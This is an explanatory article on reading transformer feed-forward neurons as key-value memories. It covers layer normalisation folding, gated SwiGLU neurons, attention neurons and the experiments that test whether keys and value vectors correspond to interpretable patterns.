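# Feed-forward neurons as key-value memories, and how the connections between them are scored

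## The parts of a transformer that the key-value reading uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all such models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (the numbers that training sets), yet early research on the inner workings of these models dealt mostly with attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out this imbalance in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and proposed a way to interpret the feed-forward layers. In their interpretation, each hidden unit of a feed-forward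 layer, or neuron, compares its input with a stored vector called the key. The neuron then adds a second stored vector, called the value, to the model's running state, and it adds more of the value when the input matches the key better.

The key-value reading uses only a few parts of a transformer. GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, has nearly all of them.

### Tokens and the residual stream

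A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds one vector of length $d$ for each token in the vocabulary, where $d$ is the width of the model. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768. GPT-2 adds each token's vector to a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text.

From here on the model keeps one vector of width $d$ at every token position, and no layer overwrites it. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck, though many papers still say "hidden state". Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream that a given layer receives at position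 $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$, for every attention and feed-forward layer that comes earlier. The equation is exact. (Models that use rotary position encoding, a scheme that acts inside the attention layers, have no $\mathrm{pos}$ term.)

The residual stream does no computing of its own. Whatever layer 2 adds to it is still there at layer 9 unless a layer in between adds the opposite, so layer 9 can respond directly to layer 2's output. Almost all of the later discussion of connections between distant neurons depends on this.

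### The feed-forward layer, neuron by neuron

Textbooks write the feed-forward layer (also called the FFN or MLP) as two matrices around a nonlinearity:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\hat{x} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the residual stream after a normalising step described below, and $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are constant vectors called biases, which some newer models leave out. In GPT-2 small, the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns 3,072 back into 768. The function $f$ acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

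Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. Call row $n$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ the key vector $k_n$ and column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ the value vector $v_n$. The same layer then reads

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n v_n + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_n = f(k_n \cdot \hat{x} + b_n).$$

The number $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, and the quantity inside $f$ is its pre-activation. Activations vary from text to text, while the key and value vectors stay fixed.

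A small example has a stream of width two, two ReLU neurons, no biases, and the input $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$. The first neuron has key $(2, 0)$ and value $(0, 3)$; the second has key $(0, 1)$ and value $(5, 5)$. The pre-activations are 2 and −1, so the activations are 2 and 0, and the layer adds $2 \times (0, 3) = (0, 6)$ to the stream. The second neuron adds nothing on this input, however large its value vector is. A neuron whose value vector points roughly opposite to its key vector would remove from the stream the component that activates it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such neurons and thought they might free up room in the stream for later layers.

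This algebra holds for an untrained layer with random weights as well as for a trained one, so it cannot by itself show that a key matches a recognisable pattern in text or that a value stores a fact.

The nonlinearity $f$, however, gives a reason to split the layer into these particular neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that without $f$, one could rotate the 3,072 hidden numbers by any orthogonal matrix and undo the rotation inside $W_{\text{out}}$. The layer would then compute the same function with an entirely different set of neurons. Because $f$ acts on each number separately, a general rotation changes the result, which makes the hidden numbers a natural set of units to examine. Researchers call this a privileged basis, and the residual stream does not have one.

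### Layer normalisation

Before a layer uses the residual stream, the model normalises it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu(x)$ of the stream's $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The output is the $\hat{x}$ of the feed-forward formula. If a neuron's input is normalised in this way, one cannot simply take the inner product of its key vector with something an earlier layer added to the raw stream. Most of the difficulty goes away with a standard rewriting called folding.

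The scale goes first. Multiplying coordinate $j$ of the stream by $\gamma_j$ and then by the key's $j$-th entry gives the same result as multiplying the key's entry by $\gamma_j$ once, in advance. Subtracting the stream's mean likewise has the same effect on the inner product as subtracting the mean of the rescaled key from each of its entries. The shift $\beta$ adds the same amount to the pre-activation on every text, so it can join the bias. With these changes,

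$$k_n \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) + b_n = \frac{\tilde{k}_n \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + \tilde{b}_n,$$

where $\tilde{k}_n$ is the rescaled and centred key vector and $\tilde{b}_n = b_n + k_n \cdot \beta$. The division by $\sigma(x)$ stays behind, because the standard deviation depends on the text.

Now put the residual stream sum in place of $x$. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the stream as a sum of fixed vectors $u_s$, each multiplied by a number $c_s$: a value vector times its activation, for instance, or an embedding times one. The pre-activation becomes

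$$z_n = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_{s} c_s\,(\tilde{k}_n \cdot u_s) + \tilde{b}_n.$$

Every term has the same denominator, because the model computes one standard deviation from the whole stream at that position. Suppose two earlier neurons supply 6 and 3 to the sum. With $\sigma = 3$ they contribute 2 and 1 to the pre-activation, and with $\sigma = 1.5$ they contribute 4 and 2. The first contributes twice as much as the second either way, so one can rank the inputs to a given neuron without knowing $\sigma$. This makes it practical to score earlier neurons by inner products.

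Comparisons across layers are less reliable. Wang notes that the strength of a path through several layers carries a further uncertain factor at each step, and Elhage and colleagues raise a similar problem with comparing paths that run through different sets of layers. Removing a contribution, such as the first neuron's output, from the stream also changes the denominator $\sigma$, and with it the share of every other term. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant fixed at the value the model computed. The split is then exact on the original input, but it predicts the result of a deletion only approximately.

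Meta's Llama 2 and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so folding needs only the rescaling. Readers who compare published key vectors should also check whether they have been folded. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 3.0.0 of TransformerLens, a library for this kind of analysis, introduced a loader in April 2026 that keeps the original weights and folds them only on request.

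### Gated neurons

Most recent open models have a slightly different feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. In the most widely used variant, SwiGLU, the activation is

$$a_n = \mathrm{Swish}(k_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot \hat{x}) \times (k_n^{\text{lin}} \cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

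The first factor is the gate term and the second is the linear term. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer kept the comparison fair by cutting the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model of width 768. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 1.636 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU model. Shazeer did not explain the improvement.

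*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen models all adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses GEGLU, the same design with GELU in the gate, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). That paper calls the two input vectors together the "reading weights". In model code, the matrix for the gate input is usually called Gate-Proj, the one for the linear input Up-Proj, and the one for the output Down-Proj, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

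Gating changes the key-value reading in two ways. A GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so the neuron either adds its value vector or does next to nothing. A gated neuron with a gate input of 3 and a linear term of −2 has an activation of about −5.7, so it subtracts about 5.7 times its value vector. A gated neuron can therefore push the stream in either of two opposite directions, depending on the text. Earlier outputs also enter the activation twice, once through each input vector, and the model multiplies the two sums. The activation is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from the earlier outputs, although each of the two sums still splits exactly as in the formula for $z_n$.

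### From the stream to a probability

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\ell_{w'}}}.$$

The step from the residual stream to the logits is linear apart from the shared denominator, so each vector in the residual stream sum raises or lowers each token's logit by some amount, and these amounts add up. Changes in probability do not. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others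 changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others produces the same probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. For this reason, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) centres the unembedding matrix as well as the key vectors before comparing directions.

### Attention neurons

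An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (twelve in GPT-2 small). Each head compares position $i$ with every position $p$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax over these comparisons gives the attention weights $\alpha_{i,p}$, which determine how much position $i$ takes from position $p$. The head then multiplies the normalised stream at each position by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. In GPT-2 small, the vectors between $W_V$ and $W_O$ have only 64 dimensions per head.

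Yu and Ananiadou treat each of those dimensions as a neuron. Take row $m$ of $W_V$ as the key vector $k_m$ and column $m$ of $W_O$ as the value vector $v_m$. The output of the head at position $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{m} \Big( \sum_{p \le i} \alpha_{i,p}\,(k_m \cdot \hat{x}_p) \Big) v_m,$$

and the bracket is the activation of attention neuron $m$. Yu and Ananiadou often keep the positions apart and count one contribution for each, while Knittel and Pfister add them up as here. The vocabulary is a trap at this point: attention has its own "queries", "keys" and "values", and the key vector of an attention neuron comes from the value matrix, not from the key matrix.

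The likeness to feed-forward neurons is also incomplete. An attention neuron reads from many positions, and no nonlinearity acts on its own inner product. Rotating the 64 dimensions of a head inside $W_V$ and undoing the rotation inside $W_O$ would produce 64 different attention neurons, but the head would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues hold that it makes little sense to look for neurons where such a rotation changes nothing. The decomposition is still exact and convenient for bookkeeping, but a claim that a particular attention neuron means something needs more support than the same claim about a feed-forward neuron.

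GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons and 768 attention neurons. The final stream at any position is therefore a sum of 46,080 weighted vectors, plus embeddings and biases, all in 768 dimensions.

### Rival names

The names vary a good deal from paper to paper. Knittel and Pfister call the value vector an "output vector" because attention already has its own keys and values, and Yu and Ananiadou write "bs-value", short for before-softmax value, where most people write "logit". The main equivalents are these:

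| Term | Geva and colleagues | Yu and Ananiadou | Knittel and Pfister | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | memory cell | neuron | neuron | neuron |
| Key vector | key | subkey | input weights | read vector |
| Value vector | value | subvalue | output vector | write vector |
| Activation | memory coefficient | coefficient score | activation | – |
| Attention neuron | – | attention neuron | attention dimension | – |

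## The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The comparison with memory goes back to networks that looked up information in an explicit store. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) built such a network and tested it on questions about short stories. In one story, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple. The network must answer where the apple is.

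The network turns each sentence $i$ of the story into two vectors, $m_i$ and $c_i$, and the question into a vector $u$. It takes the inner product of $u$ with every $m_i$, passes the results through a softmax, and returns a weighted average of the $c_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot m_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i.$$

In today's terms, $m_i$ is the key and $c_i$ is the value. The network then adds $o$ to $u$ and can use the sum for another lookup, similar to how successive transformer layers add to one residual stream. On questions that need two facts from the story, the error rate fell from 62.0% with one lookup to 15.6% with two.

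Geva and colleagues set this kind of memory beside the feed-forward layer. With $N$ pairs of trained vectors in place of the sentences, and without biases, the two read

$$\mathrm{MN}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{k_n \cdot \hat{x}}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot \hat{x}}}\, v_n, \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(k_n \cdot \hat{x})\, v_n.$$

A softmax memory and a feed-forward layer differ only in how they turn inner products into weights on the value vectors. Suppose three keys give inner products of 2, 1 and −2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while ReLU turns them into 2, 1 and 0. If the first inner product rises to 4, the second softmax weight drops to 0.05, but the second ReLU activation is still 1. This is because softmax weights must sum to 1, while each ReLU activation depends only on its own inner product. A feed-forward layer can therefore add hundreds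 of value vectors at once, or none if no key matches.

The keys and values also come from different places, which the equations don't show. The 2015 network took them from the story in its input, whereas a feed-forward layer uses fixed weights. If the layer is a memory, its contents therefore come from training.

### From a remark to a research question

The inventors of the transformer had already noticed the resemblance. In the third version of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the architecture, Vaswani and colleagues included an appendix that described the feed-forward layer as attention over parameters. The current version omits this appendix, but Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) trace the observation to it in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*.

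Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) used this resemblance in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* to design a transformer without feed-forward layers. They gave each attention head a set of trained key-value pairs, which shared one softmax with the keys and values computed from the text. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, their model with 114 million parameters reached 0.98 bits per character (a measure of prediction error), the same as a transformer with 209 million. Without the trained pairs, the model did poorly. A variant that kept separate feed-forward layers and only replaced ReLU with softmax did worse than the merged design. The experiment shows that a layer built as a memory can replace a feed-forward layer, but, as Geva and colleagues observe, it reveals little about what an ordinary feed-forward layer holds.

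The key-value form is also very easy to come by. Irie and colleagues point out that gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding, for each training input $x_t$, the outer product of an error signal $e_t$ with that input. A trained linear layer therefore satisfies

$$W x = W_0 x + \sum_{t} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t,$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. The keys here are all the inputs the layer received during training, and the values are the error signals. Mathematicians have known the result in essence since the 1960s, and it applies to any linear layer, including those in image classifiers and recurrent networks. If every linear layer is a key-value memory in this sense, calling the feed-forward layer one says nothing special about it.

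The key-value reading adds something to the algebra only if it implies claims that could be false. A key vector should pick out texts that have something in common, and do so better than an arbitrary direction would. The value vector paired with it should favour the tokens that tend to follow those texts. If "lookup" is a fair description of the layer, a few well-matched cells should supply most of its output. Finally, changing a value vector should alter predictions on the texts that match its key and leave other predictions mostly alone. Geva and colleagues collected evidence on all of these claims except the last.

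### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli. It has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Its residual stream has width 1,024 and each feed-forward layer has 4,096 ReLU neurons, for 65,536 keys in total. The researchers drew ten keys at random from each layer, 160 altogether.

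For each of these keys, they computed the neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to one graduate student in natural language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student described each pattern and labelled it shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic).

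The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow. One key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", whether the word referred to footballers or to replacements in general. Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 on. A key in layer 13 responded to texts that end partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television programmes.

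A fully annotated key from layer 5 illustrates how clean these patterns are. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", sometimes as a verb (players press a button) and sometimes as a noun (a statement to the press). The annotator marked four prefixes as being about news, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of those end in "switched".

Geva and colleagues also checked the split between lower and upper layers without human judges. They took 100 keys per layer, removed the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, but had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if the keys there respond to topics more than to particular words.

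The evidence lacks a fair control. The 25 prefixes are those whose residual streams have the largest inner products with a single vector, and texts with similar streams tend to resemble each other whichever vector one chooses. Geva and colleagues' argument that a pattern shared by three prefixes would be unlikely in a random draw of sentences doesn't account for this resemblance. A fair control would give annotators the top prefixes for random vectors.

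Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran a related control on newer models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations of feed-forward neurons. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy was 0.827, against 0.798 for a transformer with random weights. The figures for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B were 0.876 and 0.837. These small margins suggest that neurons can respond to properties of text even without training, so a recognisable trigger pattern is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The comparison is indirect, however, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether a person could name the pattern that activates a neuron.

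### Whether the values fit the keys

The pairing of keys with values is a harder test, because nothing in the algebra links the two. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix to score every token, then compared the highest-scoring token with the one that came next in the text that most activated the neuron's key. For example, if that text continued with "while", they checked whether the value vector also ranked "while" first.

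In layers 1 to 10 the two tokens almost never matched. The match rate began to climb at layer 11 and reached 3.5%, or about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of roughly 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time. Pairing each value vector with the top text of some other neuron would give a stricter baseline, because a few common words follow a large share of all texts. A broader measure still shows a similar trend, with the true next token tending to rank higher in the value vector's ordering in later layers.

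Some neurons fit the description very well. The top token of one value vector in layer 15 is "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that most strongly activate its key continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues looked at the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 texts continued with the predicted token. A value vector in layer 12 whose top token is "jail" counts as a match even though only two of its key's 50 texts continue with that word.

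In the lower layers, where the test fails, the value vectors may be unrelated to the next token, or they may represent it in coordinates that later layers convert. Geva and colleagues multiply the value vectors by the unembedding matrix, which requires assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates, and they call this assumption naive. Their test therefore supports the pairing of keys and values for a minority of neurons in the upper third of one model, and is inconclusive elsewhere.

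### How many memories go into one prediction

A feed-forward layer combines many entries at once, whereas an ordinary lookup returns only the entry that matches. Geva and colleagues tested this by running the model on 4,000 random prefixes from text outside the training set. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical prefix, so the layer summed at least several hundred value vectors.

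They then compared the top token of the layer's whole output with the top token of each value vector in the layer. At every layer, the output's top token differed from every value vector's top token in at least 68% of the prefixes. This can easily happen when vectors are added. If one value vector gives three tokens the scores 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3, so the second token comes first even though neither vector ranked it first.

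Where at least one neuron did agree with the layer's output, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual neurons and combine many neurons for everything else.

Ye and colleagues have since measured something similar in gated models. They kept only the ten largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. These ten accounted for 16% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 24% in one of Llama-3.1-8B. The figures probably understate the contribution of the ten strongest neurons, because neurons in these models can also have large negative activations, which this selection would drop. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the idea that the layer looks up one or two entries.

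The feed-forward layer adds its output to what is already in the residual stream, and both affect which token ranks highest. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the stream's top token matched the model's final answer in about a third of cases within the first few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. When a feed-forward layer changed the stream's top token, the new one was rarely the layer's own top token. It was usually a third token, a compromise between the two. Geva and colleagues guess that the layer often works as a veto, lowering the score of the current top token so that another moves up. Of 100 such changes at the last layer, 66 replaced a word with an unrelated one ("people" became "same") and 34 with a related one ("later" became "earlier").

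The layer's neurons act as memory cells, and some have matching keys and values, but the layer's output is seldom the content of any one cell. The term "memory" describes individual neurons better than how the layer combines them.

### Two meanings of "key-value memory"

Researchers also use "key-value memory" in a second sense, where the memory is the whole matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ rather than a single neuron. The key is then the vector of all the layer's activations on some text, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and the value is the layer's entire output, $W_{\text{out}}a$. Meng and colleagues use this sense in ROME, a method for editing single facts in GPT models.

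The matrix sense comes from the theory of associative memory. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, define an associative memory as a matrix of the form

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, y_i h_j^{\top},$$

where the $h_j$ are input vectors, the $y_i$ are output vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between them. If the vectors have length one and are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by $h_j$ returns the outputs associated with $h_j$ and little else. Real activation vectors overlap much more than that, so associations interfere.

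A small example shows that the two senses put a memory in different places. Take a layer with three neurons and the value vectors

$$v_1 = (4, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 2), \qquad v_3 = (1, 1).$$

On text A, the activations are $(1, 1, 0)$ and the layer's output is $(4, 2)$. On text B, the activations are $(0, 1, 1)$ and the output is $(1, 3)$. If each neuron counts as a memory, there are three memories, and two of them are active on text A. If each association between a set of activations and an output counts as a memory, there are two, one for each text.

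Now suppose someone wants the output on A to be $(4, 5)$ while the output on B stays the same. Neuron 1 is active on A and not on B, so one can replace $v_1$ with $(4, 3)$ and leave the other neurons alone. Treating the matrix as the memory, one would instead look for the smallest total change to $W_{\text{out}}$ that gives both outputs. That solution spreads the edit over all three neurons:

$$v_1 = (4, 2), \qquad v_2 = (0, 3), \qquad v_3 = (1, 0).$$

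The output on A is now $(4, 2) + (0, 3) = (4, 5)$, and on B it is $(0, 3) + (1, 0) = (1, 3)$, as required. The squared changes add up to 6, compared with 9 for the edit to neuron 1 alone. However, the matrix edit alters $v_3$, the value vector of a neuron that was inactive on text A. On a text that activates only neuron 3, the matrix edit therefore changes the layer's output from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, while the edit to neuron 1 leaves it unchanged.

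The number of memories also differs. If each neuron is a memory cell, a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 memories. As an associative memory, the same layer has an entry for every possible activation vector, but the outputs can be chosen independently for at most 4,096 of them. The expansion by Irie and colleagues has one entry for every token the layer processed in training, and they stress that such decompositions are not unique. Successfully editing a fact in the matrix does not show that any neuron held it, and the matrix may not hold separable facts even if a neuron has a clean trigger pattern.

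The two senses coincide if only one neuron is active at a time, because the activation vector then points along that neuron. Wang and Sato construct a layer that comes close to this, with one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron's key is the token's embedding, and its value is the sum of the unembedding vectors of all possible next tokens, each weighted by the logarithm of its probability. A next token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of about −2.3. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, such a layer can only push unlikely tokens down. But Wang and Sato set these weights by hand. Geva and colleagues counted hundreds of active neurons, which suggests that a trained layer is far from this arrangement.

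### Matching against two vectors

Geva and colleagues used ReLU neurons in their experiments. Ye and colleagues apply the key-value equation to gated SwiGLU neurons as well, since the layer's output is still a sum of value vectors. Their labels can be confusing because they call the matrix inside Swish the key matrix and the other one the gating matrix. It is less clear what pattern a SwiGLU neuron matches, because it has two input vectors.

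Suppose the two input vectors are at right angles, with the gate vector at $(1, 0)$ and the linear vector at $(0, 1)$. The activation can be large and positive only if both coordinates of the input are positive, which restricts it to a quarter of the plane, whereas a ReLU neuron responds on half. When both vectors test for the same concept, the second test makes detection more precise. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Two perpendicular vectors can test for the same concept because a third vector can lie close to both. For example, $(1, 1)$ has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them.

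A neuron subtracts its value vector if its gate coordinate is positive and its linear coordinate is negative, so it can hold two key-value pairs with opposite values. One neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the token "when". Its gate opens if the residual stream does not already point towards "when". With the gate open, if the stream contains time-related tokens, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If the stream contains no such tokens, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

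A search for the texts that trigger a gated neuron therefore has to cover both its most positive and its most negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze did this on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. For many neurons, one extreme was much larger in magnitude than the other, and often it was also easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active only if its activation is positive, so they miss the effects of negative activations.

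A gated neuron's value vector is also harder to interpret. Reversing the signs of the linear vector and the value vector together doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, so the sign of the value vector means nothing by itself. A ReLU neuron promotes the tokens that score highest on its value vector, but a gated neuron may usually suppress them. The only way to tell is to check the sign of the linear term on actual texts.

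Small negative gate inputs can matter because Swish does not set them to zero. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that mostly removes the direction for "again" from the stream. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation and already weakly present, the gate value is slightly negative and the linear term is positive. Their product is negative, so the neuron reinforces "again" instead of removing it. A fixed pair of pattern and response therefore does not fully describe this neuron.

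### Comparing a neuron's input with its output

One can also compare a neuron's value vector with the vectors it uses to read its input. A neuron whose value points along its key strengthens what it has detected, while one whose value points in the opposite direction removes it. Neither kind links one thing to another, as people usually expect a memory to do.

Gerstner and Schütze measured this with the cosine between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They took every feed-forward neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and sorted them into six classes, treating cosines between −0.5 and 0.5 as near zero. For the gate vector they ignored the sign. The words in brackets are the tokens affected by an example neuron of each class in OLMo-7B:

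| Cosine of linear and value vectors | Gate vector aligned with value vector | Gate vector near a right angle to value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment ("review") | conditional enrichment ("well") |
| Near zero | proportional change ("when") | orthogonal output ("there") |
| Below −0.5 | depletion ("again") | conditional depletion ("these") |

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The remaining three quarters of the model's neurons count as "orthogonal output", the class closest to a memory that maps a pattern to something new. But many of them fall in this class only because the cut-off is set at 0.5. Their scores mostly lean towards enrichment or depletion rather than clustering around zero.

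These cosines can be used to test the algebra. Two random vectors in a space of a thousand or more dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so values above 0.5 in a large share of neurons must come from training. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and linear vectors of most neurons are nearly perpendicular, which they connect with double checking. Random vectors would be nearly perpendicular too, which makes this weaker evidence, so the case for double checking rests on the individual neurons they examined.

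The cosines are rarely close to 1, and the main cluster of neurons is clearly below 1 even in the middle layers, where enrichment is most common. Gerstner and Schütze take this to mean that the neurons add related information rather than only amplifying their input. A neuron might detect "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". If so, a positive cosine is compatible with stored associations, and the weights alone don't show whether a neuron recalls a related fact or strengthens a guess already in the residual stream.

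In all 12 models, the median cosine between the linear and value vectors is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons enrich the representation of whatever the text is about, and that the last ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by switching the neurons off, and they chose their example neurons from the last layers partly because those are easy to interpret. The pattern may also depend on gating, since earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2, which has no gates, the neurons that remove their own input are mostly in the early layers.

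## Finding the neurons that write the answer

Llama-7B completes "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Thousands of feed-forward neurons are active on this text, but only some add a vector that directly raises the probability of "basketball". Yu and Ananiadou call these value neurons, to distinguish them from earlier neurons that help activate them. Finding value neurons requires knowing which tokens each neuron's output favours and how much that output changes the prediction on the given text.

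### Reading value vectors as lists of tokens

The 2020 study of keys and values multiplied value vectors by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens they make more likely, an operation called vocabulary projection. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used it to describe each neuron's output as a small update to the prediction.

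Let $e_w$ be the unembedding vector of token $w$. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron that adds $a_n v_n$ to the residual stream changes the logit of $w$ by

$$a_n\,(e_w \cdot v_n).$$

The inner product gives each neuron a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the activation multiplies every token's score by the same number. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on one text and 0.5 on another, the ranking is the same on both, but the scores are six times as large on the first. A negative activation reverses the ranking.

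Geva and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of these rankings. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of GPT-2 small and of the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the 2020 study. Graduate students then looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each vector for patterns that covered at least four tokens. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector, for example, include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". For comparison, the researchers also projected random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and the complete outputs of feed-forward layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern, leaving out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words:

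| Projected vector | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vector | 16% | 22.7% |
| Output of a whole layer | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The 2020 study of the keys lacked this kind of control. The control shows that people find some patterns in random lists too, but weaker ones. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens to a shared meaning, compared with 4% for the random vectors. The output of a whole layer is harder to read than a random vector, which fits the earlier finding that a layer's top token rarely matches that of any single neuron.

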